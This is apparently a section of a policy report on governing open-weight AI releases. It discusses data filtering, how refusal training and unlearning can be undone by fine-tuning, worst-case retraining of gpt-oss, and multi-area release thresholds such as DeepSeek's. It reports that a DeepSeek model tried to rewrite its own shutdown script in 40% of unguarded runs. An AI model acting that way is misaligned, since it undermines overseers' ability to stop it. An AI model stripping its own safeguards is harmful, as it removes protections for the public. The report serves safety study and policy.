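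Suppose three models all fail to explain how to grow a certain pathogen. The first has been trained to refuse, the second has been trained to unlearn the information, and the third never had it in its training data. An ordinary test might not tell them apart, but the difference matters once someone has the weights and can retrain them. A little retraining is enough to make the first model answer. The second is often not much safer. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning restored abilities that a model had supposedly unlearned, which suggests that unlearning tends to hide knowledge without destroying it. The third model has to be trained on the subject from the beginning, which requires the missing material.

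Filtering requires the developer to decide what to remove before training, so correcting a mistake may mean training again. Broadening the filter to catch more dangerous material also removes more material on ordinary biology or computer science.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026 and published the weights on November 4. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is Kimi K3 with far more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of areas. Moonshot found hacking material in both the text and the reinforcement-learning tasks used in this later training. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed this material from both and kept the general programming material. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new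 Kimi model* quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts and compared the two on an in-house test of how well models find and exploit real software flaws. The scores below are from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
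|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the hacking material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. It also put the model just below DeepSeek's open-weight model instead of just above it. Yet the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57 percentage points from one model to the next. The removal took away 9.5 of those points, about a sixth of the gain, or about 27% on the log-odds scale that the ECI formula uses. By either measure, the model kept most of the new hacking skill.

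The most likely reason is that hacking is largely ordinary programming. To exploit a flaw, a hacker has to read unfamiliar code, guess where it will misbehave, write a program to test the guess, and fix that program when it fails. A model that practises these steps on harmless software gets better at them.

But Moonshot's cuts applied only to the later stages of training. Whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking during pretraining was still in the weights when the new training began, and the filter may have missed some material. A model that had never read about exploits might be much worse at writing them. So the experiment shows that developers can separate hacking from coding to some extent, but not how much further a stricter filter would separate them.

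It is also unclear how much the cuts weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro at ordinary programming, if at all. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, it scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for Kimi K3. The model is therefore still very strong at programming. But these comparisons are with other models, and the version without the cuts may have been better still.

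Both versions of K3.1 Pro would almost certainly fall on the same side of a limit on the general score, because a change of this size in one area barely moves an average over dozens of benchmarks. The limit would therefore give developers no reason to make such cuts. The weaker version is consistent with premise 2, which only sets a ceiling on danger, but it is a reason not to ban every model above the limit.

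It is also some evidence for Burnham's "contingent" world, in which abilities rise together because developers train them together. If Moonshot can lower one ability without much effect on related ones, another team can presumably raise a single ability too.

### Tencent, Alibaba and the cost to defenders

Tencent released its open-weight model Hy4 on November 4. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the company restricted the model's cybersecurity training to "defensive" content. Tencent filtered out exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and penetration testing (attacking a system with permission, to find its weaknesses). This list of removed subjects is weaker evidence than Moonshot's comparison of two versions, because K3.1 Pro shows how much skill can survive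 such a removal.

Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* lists Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot among the companies whose recent models are weaker at attack and better at defence. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model, a precaution that doesn't depend on filters working. The background was a draft rule, published by China's Ministry of Commerce in October, that would ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks. Such a rule gives developers a reason to weaken their models' hacking ability in particular.

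Making a model weak at cyberattacks may also make it less useful to defenders. Analysts reverse engineer malicious software to find out what it does, and companies hire penetration testers to find security holes before criminals do. When Hugging Face needed to analyse an attack in July 2026, commercial models refused, so it used GLM 5.2. A model that had learned almost nothing about attack code would have complied but might have been little help.

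Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", though no method can eliminate the risk. Moonshot's numbers are consistent with that judgement.

### Filtering biology

Dangerous biological knowledge may be easier to separate from the rest of what a model knows. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a release policy statement from an American developer of open-weight models, argues that much of this knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, such as which reagents and conditions work. A model learns these from particular documents and cannot easily work them out by reasoning. Hacking knowledge is different because a model with access to a computer can try something and see whether it works.

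The main test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and filtered the training text for some of them. They used a keyword search to find documents that might concern biological threats, then a classifier to choose which of those to discard. The filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about knowledge that could help with biological weapons, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on unrelated subjects.

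The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training. Safeguards added after pretraining, including unlearning, had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. At roughly 100,000 tokens per book, that is about 3,000 books. The computing cost of training so small a model on that much text is modest, so an attacker's main obstacle is collecting enough specialised text. This would stop many amateurs, but probably not a government laboratory.

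Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic got a milder result in the same year. Their filter cut a model's advantage over guessing by about a third on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with little effect on other subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model, though it lacks the dangerous knowledge, can still use it when somebody supplies it in the prompt or lets the model search for it. This is the main weakness of their method. Filtering therefore protects best against people who cannot find the material themselves, and less well when the model has a web browser and the material is online.

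Another reason for caution is that the models were small, with about a sixtieth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. Thinking Machines considers the question open, because a more capable model might work out what the filter removed, and because dangerous knowledge may be too hard to separate cleanly from ordinary technical knowledge.

A third challenge comes from OpenAI, which roughly halved several of its biology datasets before training gpt-oss but did not do so for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general scores. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the two models after training both to stop refusing. They found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as expected from its general ability, so halving the data had no substantial effect.

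This is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*. If twenty documents describe the same finding, a model trained on only ten of them can still learn it, but removing all twenty prevents that. So a developer's statement that it "reduced" or "filtered" the biology data is weak evidence of what the model can do until somebody tests it. Wallace and colleagues also conclude, reassuringly, that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on the biology it had missed.

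The high correlation that Ren and colleagues found between general scores and biology knowledge thus describes models trained in the usual way. O'Brien and colleagues trained models that don't follow this pattern, with little extra compute, at least for small models. A regulator who has only a model's general score cannot tell whether that model follows it.

### What refusals conceal

A score at release describes one configuration of weights, tools and computation per task. Anyone who downloads the model can change any of these. Its refusals are the easiest to change, and Dombrowski and colleagues, of the research organisation FAR.AI, built their toolkit to measure what happens when refusals are removed.

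The toolkit estimates a model's "effective dangerous capability" as

accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. Compliance is the share of requests the model answers from a separate set of about 1,100 openly harmful ones in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The safety gap is accuracy multiplied by compliance with the safeguards removed, minus the same product with them in place.

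Suppose a small model has an accuracy of 40% and a large one 70%, and both comply with 10% of harmful requests. Multiplying accuracy by compliance rate gives effective capabilities of 0.04 and 0.07, so both look harmless. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 95%, effective capability becomes 0.38 for the small model and 0.67 for the large one. It rises by 0.34 for the small model and 0.60 for the large one, although both originally refused equally often.

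Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the gap widened with model size. The measure is crude because accuracy and compliance come from different questions, and random guessing gets a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right. But the widening gap does show why a safety test of the released version becomes more misleading as models improve.

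An advantage of a general score is that refusal training does not lower it much, because it consists of results on ordinary tasks, which models seldom refuse. A regulator who relied on it would not have mistaken a model trained to refuse for a weak one. The drawback is that the score also does not reflect data filtering, which is much harder to undo than refusal training.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

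Retraining can add skill as well as remove refusals, and premise 3 depends mainly on how much skill it can add. Wallace and colleagues tried to measure this for gpt-oss before OpenAI published it in August 2025. They took the role of an attacker who had expertise in reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have built a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's best training methods, they tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

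After retraining, the model did substantially better on many biology tests, mostly because it no longer refused to answer and had access to a web browser. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored 0 because it refused them all, while the retrained model beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, despite extra training on that task.

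In hacking, by contrast, the retrained model did only slightly better on professional-level puzzles, and the difference was within the margin of error. Other ways of improving its performance, including extra examples to learn from and choosing the best of several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points. No model, including OpenAI's closed model o3, succeeded in the simulated networks without hints.

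The model failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. These are general weaknesses in an agent, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to overcome them, so further training on hacking did little. This fits the "deep" world better than the contingent one, at least for hacking in 2025.

The researchers also considered attackers who keep trying after a failure, and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker who searches published source code for flaws on a private machine can make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably alert somebody. More computation per task therefore adds more danger in some kinds of attack than in others.

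OpenAI based its conclusion on two comparisons, the first with o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" level of capability. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models scored about the same. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss never scored above o3. If o3 was below the High level, so was the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that OpenAI could make.

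The second comparison was with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, open-weight models that people could already download. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the best at biology, though often by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was possible.

The study is the best evidence in favour of premise 3. A capable team worked hard to make a model dangerous, but the model's cybersecurity ability barely improved. If every model responded this way, a regulator could account for later training with a margin of a few points on the capability score.

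Thinking Machines ran a related test in 2026 on two of its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It trained versions that complied with harmful requests and found they gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weight models did. That test was less demanding because it removed refusals without also trying to build up dangerous skills.

### Kimi K3, three months later

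Kimi K3 is the best counterexample to relying on one capability score. When it came out, it scored close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. But its cyber score was 32%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A regulator could reasonably have concluded that Kimi K3 posed no great cyber threat.

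Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same model with more training, came out less than three months after those weights. Its score on Moonshot's hacking test rose from 33.3% to 81% when hacking material was removed from the training, and to 90.5% when it was left in. The odds of solving a hacking task rose by a factor of about 8.5 in the released version and 19 in the unfiltered one, while the odds on Moonshot's test of long programming tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.2. These ratios don't directly compare gains in skill, because scores climb more steeply on some tests than on others. Still, *m*, the most that later training can add, was at least 57 points on this hacking test, and the coding score would have been little help in predicting that.

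Unlike a typical downloader, Moonshot had a large amount of computing power, knew the model better than anyone, and may have started from a version of K3 that it never published. Few others could have matched the result in three months. But the weights are permanently public, so the limit in premise 3 has to hold for the most capable people who will ever work on them.

Training added much more to Kimi K3 than to gpt-oss, and the breadth of the training may be the reason. OpenAI gave gpt-oss, which had already been through extensive general training, a few extra steps in one subject. Moonshot trained K3 much further on everything. If a lack of general skill as an agent was what limited both models at hacking, only broad training would help. The size of *m* would then depend on how much general training the developer had left undone, which a score at release does not measure.

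It is less certain what smaller groups can do. *Feyospace-v1* (September 2026) describes how seven independent researchers used further training to improve the cyber skills of existing open-weight models, handling every stage from the data to the final evaluation. They call the cost of producing good training examples a serious obstacle because it can exceed the cost of the training itself. The project shows that a team of seven can now attempt the kind of work that Wallace and colleagues had attributed to a well-funded attacker a year earlier.

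### How the gpt-oss reasoning has aged

OpenAI's finding about gpt-oss may well still be right, but the argument built on it is now harder to repeat. In 2025, OpenAI judged the strongest released models to be well below its High level in cybersecurity, so being weaker than o3 implied that a model was not dangerous. By 2026, Anthropic was keeping Mythos Preview out of general release because of its cyber skills. An open-weight model can now be weaker than the best closed model and still be dangerous. The argument was already weaker for biology in 2025, because OpenAI was treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in that area.

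Results on simulated networks show a similar pattern. In 2025, all models scored zero on OpenAI's networks unless they had hints. A year later, Kimi K3 completed AISI's long network attack in one of ten runs, though nobody had retrained it for the purpose. The tests differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but zero no longer looks like the expected score for an open-weight model.

Methods of getting more from a model have also had time to improve since August 2025, so any limit OpenAI measured then applies only to the methods of that time. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that their agents had only basic tools. Other researchers had already got better results by dividing the work among several agents. An attacker in 2027 can combine the 2025 weights with the tools, data and teacher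 models of 2027.

Wallace and colleagues wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach the High level, and safe releases would need new methods to stop people from training models to do harmful tasks. Data filtering is the most promising method so far, but the evidence for it is much stronger in biology than in hacking.

### How rarely developers test for later changes

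Most developers of open-weight models have not published a study like OpenAI's. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found that Meta generally gave no figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models, that Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 had a short section on refusals, and that DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1. None of the three appeared to have tested a model with its safeguards removed.

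In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND publication from May 2026, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that developers designed most existing evaluations for closed models, which leaves out risks specific to open weights. They propose four approaches to fill the gap. Of the 37 open-weight model families they reviewed, all released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, one met all four and most met none.

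The review ends before Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the filtered models of the autumn, so practice may have improved since. But a regulator setting the limit at *c* − *m* needs a value of *m* for each model, and nobody appears to have measured one for most models. The existing measurements vary too widely to suggest a default. OpenAI was able to add about four points to the hacking scores of gpt-oss, while Moonshot added between 48 and 57 to those of Kimi K3.

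## Release rules with several thresholds

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had the same general score, but GLM-5.3 seems to have been better at hacking. A regulator could therefore base the release decision on a capability profile, with a separate score for each danger area. The decision is still a yes or no, so the regulator needs a rule for turning several scores into one answer.

### Average, maximum or combination

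Suppose evaluators score three models from 0 to 100 on cyberattack, biology and autonomy (the ability to carry out long tasks without human help).

| Model | Cyber | Biology | Autonomy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

A rule based on the average score might withhold any model that averages above 60. This rule would withhold only model C. Model A has the same average as model B, so its developer may publish it despite its cyber score of 90.

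An any-area rule might withhold any model that scores above 80 in at least one area. This rule would withhold only A. C is fairly strong in every area but never reaches 80, so it would be released.

A joint rule withholds a model only if the model is strong in several areas at once. If the rule requires a score of at least 65 in all three areas, it withholds only model C.

The right rule depends on the harm. A criminal who wants to break into computers needs only cyber skill, so A's weakness in biology doesn't make it any safer, though the average rule treats it as if it did. Other harms require several abilities together. An AI agent that broke into a laboratory's systems, worked out what to make there and managed the project for weeks would need all three. If each ability has to be at least 65, only C could do it.

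A regulator worried about both kinds of harm can block a model's release if any score is above 80 or if all three are at least 65. This rule blocks A and C and allows B. No limit on the average score could block A and allow B, because their averages are the same.

Giving cyber more weight would separate A from B, but some other area would then have less weight. Suppose there are three specialists, each with 90 in a different area and 30 in the other two. If the weights add up to 1 and an area has weight *w*, the specialist in that area has a weighted average of 30 + 60*w*. The mean of the three specialists' weighted averages is always 50, and B's weighted average is also 50 whatever the weights. At least one specialist therefore scores no higher than B. So any cutoff on a weighted average that allows B also allows a model that scores 90 in a dangerous area.

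Another advantage of separate limits is that nobody has to decide how many points of cyber skill equal a point of biology, as they would to calculate an average. The cyber limit could be completing a long network attack, and the biology limit could be giving a novice a certain amount of help.

### Profiles are only partly ordered

C scores higher than B in every area, so a rule that blocks the release of B should also block the release of C. A and C can't be ranked this way, because A scores higher in cyber and C scores higher in biology and autonomy. Mathematicians call this a partial order because some pairs can be ranked and others can't. Premise 1 requires that every pair can be ranked.

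With a profile, the boundary between models that developers may publish and models they must withhold is a surface in a space with one dimension for each danger area. With a single score, it is a point on a line. People have to choose the surface's shape, and each of the three rules above gives a different one.

Two models lack a definite order less often when scores in the three areas are more strongly correlated. If the scores were independent, one of two randomly chosen models would be ahead in all three areas a quarter of the time (2 × ½³). If the scores instead followed bell curves and each pair of areas had a correlation of 0.79, the average Zhu found among ordinary benchmarks, one model would be ahead in all three about 68% of the time. The remaining pairs tend to be models of similar overall strength, which are also the ones a single limit handles least well.

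A partial order still helps when one model is clearly weaker. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lets a developer do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. METR's (2025) sample framework, based on the Code, has a separate section for such models. To qualify, a model must not outperform the earlier one on any relevant benchmark. B could qualify by comparison with C, but A could not.

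### DeepSeek's four areas and three levels

DeepSeek adopted a form of the any-area rule on December 3, 2026, when it published a 12-page *AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (including large-scale persuasion and deception) and loss of control (including models that copy or improve themselves). DeepSeek assigns a level in each area separately because, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains, a model that is behind on average could still be among the most dangerous in one area, which is the problem with model A.

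The level depends on how the model compares with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions.

| Level in an area | Ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, protective measures, testing without guardrails, committee approval |
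| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, committee approval |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. At L2, the company must also consider releasing the model in stages, and it prioritizes protective measures that still work after release. Removing dangerous material from the training data would qualify, but a filter on DeepSeek's own servers would not.

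The strictest level a model reaches in any area decides how it can be released. Suppose the strongest open-weight models score 60 in each area of the earlier example and the leading closed models score 80. Model B is then at L1 in every area, so DeepSeek could publish it under the standard procedure. Model C is at L2 in every area. Model A is at L1 in biology and autonomy but at L3 in cyber, and because of its cyber score alone, DeepSeek would have to keep the weights private unless it can document a margin.

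Rules like this give developers a reason to weaken a model in one area, which a limit on the general score does not. If DeepSeek V4.1-Flash were the reference for cyber, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be at L1 on Moonshot's hacking test. The version trained without Moonshot's cuts would be at L2 or higher and need a red-line analysis. The example also shows how close together models on different levels can be.

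### Weights and hosted service

DeepSeek decides whether to publish a model's weights separately from whether to offer the model on its website and API. It may approve a model for the website and API but not for release as open weights.

The company will test every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its hosted service, because people who run the published weights won't have those filters. In a recent Concordia AI evaluation reported by ChinaTechNews, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails, compared with 12% with them.

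Testing without filters is still less demanding than what OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because it leaves the refusal training in place and does not measure how much skill further training could add.

The safety margin is meant to cover the remaining uncertainty. Exame (2026) describes it as the distance between the risk left after protective measures and the level the company considers unacceptable. It is therefore a margin of risk, not of capability like the *m* in premise 3. According to 程, DeepSeek's assessors record each harm's severity and likelihood, how uncertain they are and why, and how much the release adds to risk, alone and combined with other releases.

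A margin of risk can account for things that a capability score leaves out, such as how fast browser makers ship fixes, but it is much harder to calculate. 程 lists how to quantify it among the problems the whole industry has yet to solve. DeepSeek acknowledges, in a passage quoted in the Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and early international discussion. Two careful experts could disagree about whether a given model has a margin at all.

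If DeepSeek cannot show one, it has alternatives to cancelling the release. Inc. Russia mentions delaying it, substituting another version or limiting particular abilities. If a rule based on the average score blocked C, its developer would have to weaken the whole model or guess which ability to cut. With a profile, the developer of A knows that the problem is cyber capability.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta

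Separate thresholds were already common among American companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers. Most of these policies describe dangerous levels of capability and compare test results with those levels. The twelve developers do not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, which publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

The companies choose different areas. They also revise their frameworks often, so the table gives the date of each version. Anthropic has changed its policy since the version shown.

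| Company | Version | Areas with thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, AI research |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research, models undermining human control |
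| Meta | April 2026 | Cyber, chemical and biological, loss of control |
| DeepSeek | December 2026 | Cyber, chemical and biological, harmful manipulation, loss of control |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote these rules mainly for closed models, but the rules also affect open-weight releases. When a model crosses a threshold, each framework calls for stronger security so that thieves cannot copy the weights. A company cannot protect weights from theft and also publish them, so in practice a model that crosses a threshold in even one dangerous area has to stay closed.

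OpenAI reasoned this way before it published gpt-oss. Google DeepMind keeps its Gemini models closed and publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models. Anthropic keeps all its Claude models closed, so it has never had to use its framework to decide whether to publish weights.

Meta has more reason to address the question directly. A commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, interpreted the company's original framework to mean that Meta would keep a dangerous model's weights private but might still offer the model through its own service. Meta would stop development only if it could not reduce the danger and the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The word "uniquely" makes this test hard to meet, because a model only as dangerous as an existing one would not qualify.

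Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced that document in April 2026, added loss of control to the two earlier areas. It defines thresholds by catastrophic outcomes, which are closer to risk than benchmark scores are. Evaluators still need tests to judge whether a model could bring about such an outcome. The framework soon became relevant to open weights in practice, because Meta released an open model called Muse Glimmer in August and promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

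Meta's earlier record is a reason for caution. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 the company released the weights of its most advanced models without publishing an assessment of them against its own framework, which did not commit it to publishing one.

### Tiers of openness

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels propose tiers that set how openly a developer may share a model. A model would move to a more open tier only when there is credible evidence that its risks are manageable. Evaluators and standard-setters outside the companies, including government AI safety institutes, would define the thresholds.

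DeepSeek's policy allows it to publish an L1 model after a standard assessment because stronger models are already available in each area. The Centre's proposal would instead require the developer to provide positive evidence of safety, and the existence of a stronger model elsewhere would not count as such evidence.

Intermediate tiers also allow options between full release and no release. A developer could give the weights of model A to security companies that agree to protect them and offer everyone else a hosted version. Defenders would keep some of the benefit, though each additional company holding the weights could leak them. Özcan and colleagues combine the proposal with better safeguards inside models and a society better prepared for misuse. Better preparation could change where a threshold should be even if models stayed the same.

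### Missing areas and combined harms

If a profile leaves out an area, that area has, in effect, no limit. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in April 2025. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own five months later, and DeepSeek now includes it too. A model that is highly skilled at manipulation but has no other dangerous skill could therefore cross a threshold at Google DeepMind and DeepSeek but none at OpenAI.

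Under an any-area rule, adding an area can only make the rule stricter, so a company that chooses its own areas has a commercial reason to choose few. An outside body could set the list, but it couldn't include dangers that nobody has thought of either. For those dangers, a general score can serve as the kind of warning that Pachocki wants from prediction loss.

Separate limits can miss harms that require several capabilities at once, especially when the limits come from comparison with other models. Suppose people can already download three specialist models, with scores of (70, 40, 40), (40, 70, 40) and (40, 40, 70) in cyber, biology and autonomy. A new model with scores of (68, 68, 68) is below the best available score of 70 in every area, so DeepSeek's method would put it at L1 throughout. Yet it would be the first published model able to cause a harm that requires 65 in all three areas.

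Connecting the three specialist models might give much the same result, in which case the new model adds little. But software that passes work between models can lose information at each step, and a single model may be much easier to use. Evaluators would have to test the connected models to find out how much the new one adds.

A developer can handle some of these cases by defining an area by the harm instead of the skill. DeepSeek's loss-of-control category does this for self-replication, which takes both hacking ability and the ability to act alone for a long time. The other remedy is a joint limit like the one that stops C. Four areas can be combined in eleven ways, so a regulator could not sensibly set a limit for every combination. It would have to start from particular ways a model could cause harm and work out which abilities each one requires.

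### Companies grading themselves

DeepSeek selects the models it compares itself with, runs the tests, sets the red lines and judges the margin. The policy includes some protection against overly favorable grading. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that evaluate safety must be independent of the teams that manage releases. An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the publication of any model at L2 or L3.

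The committee's members come from DeepSeek's own management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). Some members will therefore have worked on the product whose release they are judging. The committee may invite outside experts but does not have to.

With each model, DeepSeek plans to publish the areas it assessed, a summary of the results, including external ones, and its reasons for releasing the model. Outsiders will then be able to check part of its reasoning, which would be a considerable change. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'* (2025) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that DeepSeek tested its models for severe risks, but the company did not announce the results. The Bulgarian report cites an October 2026 SemiAnalysis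 count that found published safety tests for only about 31 of 857 models (3.6%) from nine leading Chinese companies.

But DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of the margin for the most capable models, where outside checking would matter most. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep voluntary safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. A rival's release could create such a conflict within days.

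A weakness of company rules is that companies grade their own models. This is less of a problem for a general score, because independent organisations such as Epoch AI already calculate one from benchmarks that many people can run. Far fewer people can judge whether a model gives dangerous help with biology, and they may need to keep their questions secret. A profile therefore depends more on institutions such as AISI and CAISI, which can run sensitive tests and have no product to sell.

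### False alarms

More tests also mean more chances of an error. Suppose a safe model is close enough to the limit in each of four areas that each test wrongly puts it over 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

With ten areas, a model below every limit would have a 40% chance of failing at least one because of scoring errors. The chance is lower if the errors tend to occur together, for example because the same leaked questions inflated several scores. A model far below all the limits would almost never fail.

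A regulator could bring the total back down to 5% by raising each limit until each test wrongly flags a safe model 1.3% of the time, but more dangerous models would then get through. Suppose a model's test result varies around its true ability with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a dangerous model's true ability is 3 points above a safe model's. Raising the limit to cut the error rate from 5% to 1.3% would reduce the chance of catching the dangerous model from 91% to 78%.

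Repeating the test produces fewer false alarms than using the higher limit and catches the dangerous model more often. If evaluators withhold a model only when it exceeds the original limit twice in the same area, the false-alarm rate drops to 0.25% per area and 1% over four areas, and they catch the dangerous model 83% of the time. However, any model that fails the first test needs a second. Repetition also doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing, because the second result will be wrong in the same way.

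A false alarm is also easier to correct than a miss. If further tests clear a model that was held back, the developer can still publish it, although defenders and researchers go without it in the meantime. Nobody can withdraw the weights of a dangerous model after release. This is a good reason to accept more false alarms in a rule for open weights than in one for hosted models.

### A general score that decides what to test

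Full testing in every area takes time, money and scarce experts. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in 2025. Among the ten most popular, the largest was about 400 times the size of the smallest. No institute could examine them all, and examining most of them would waste its time.

Defenders of a general score can therefore propose a more limited use for it in a two-stage rule. The score determines which models get full testing, and the results in each danger area determine which ones developers may publish. Heim and Koessler's compute filter and Anthropic's 2026 proposal for mandatory testing have the same structure.

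In the earlier example, with bell curves and a correlation of 0.9, regulators who fully test every model with a general score above 1 would test 16% of models. That group would include about 99% of the models that are dangerous in the given area. A release limit at the same score would block all 16%, most of which are safe.

The filter becomes much worse as the correlation weakens. At a correlation of 0.5, close to what Ren and colleagues found for practical exploit skill in 2024 chat models, the filter would miss about 40% of the dangerous models. To catch 99% of them, regulators would have to test about 80% of all models, so the filter would save little work.

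Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are a favourable case for the two-stage rule. They have the same general score, so a filter with any threshold below that score would have sent both for testing. The cyber tests could then have shown how their cyber capabilities differ.

DeepSeek's policy also has two stages, but the first tests every candidate for open release in all four areas instead of using a general score. The resulting levels determine which candidates need a red-line analysis. This is practical for a company that publishes a few large models a year, but not for the thousands of people who publish modified versions of somebody else's model.

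To catch dangerous specialized models, a regulator could add two checks to the general score. The first is a short, cheap test in each danger area, which would catch some specialized models with a low general score. For the second, the regulator would ask developers whether they had trained the model heavily on exploits or pathogens, and would require full testing if they had, whatever the model's score. An honest security researcher would probably disclose such training, but a criminal would not ask for permission to release the model.

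Both checks apply before publication, but a model that avoids full testing can still gain skills afterwards. The filter's threshold therefore needs its own margin for later training, and the regulator should lower the threshold if people find ways to make small models more capable. Setting it too low leads to some unnecessary tests, which is much less harmful than keeping harmless models unpublished, as the single-scale rule does when its limit is too low.

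## Comparing a model with what is already available

Setting a separate threshold for each danger area still relies on premise 4, that a fixed level of ability marks unacceptable risk. This premise can be false even if the measurements are perfect. Suppose one scale ranked models correctly, so that a model at 170 was better at everything than a model at 165. The harm from releasing the model at 170 would still depend on how many people could afford to run it, how well their targets defended themselves, and whether attackers already had something as good.

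Suppose that those conditions never changed, but that models had several abilities that varied independently. No single score would work, but a regulator could set a permanent limit for each ability. That capability has many dimensions and that risk depends on more than capability are therefore separate objections to the single-scale rule. A regulator could address the first by using a capability profile, but addressing the second would take a limit that changes with conditions, or a rule that compares each new model with what people can already use.

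### Marginal risk

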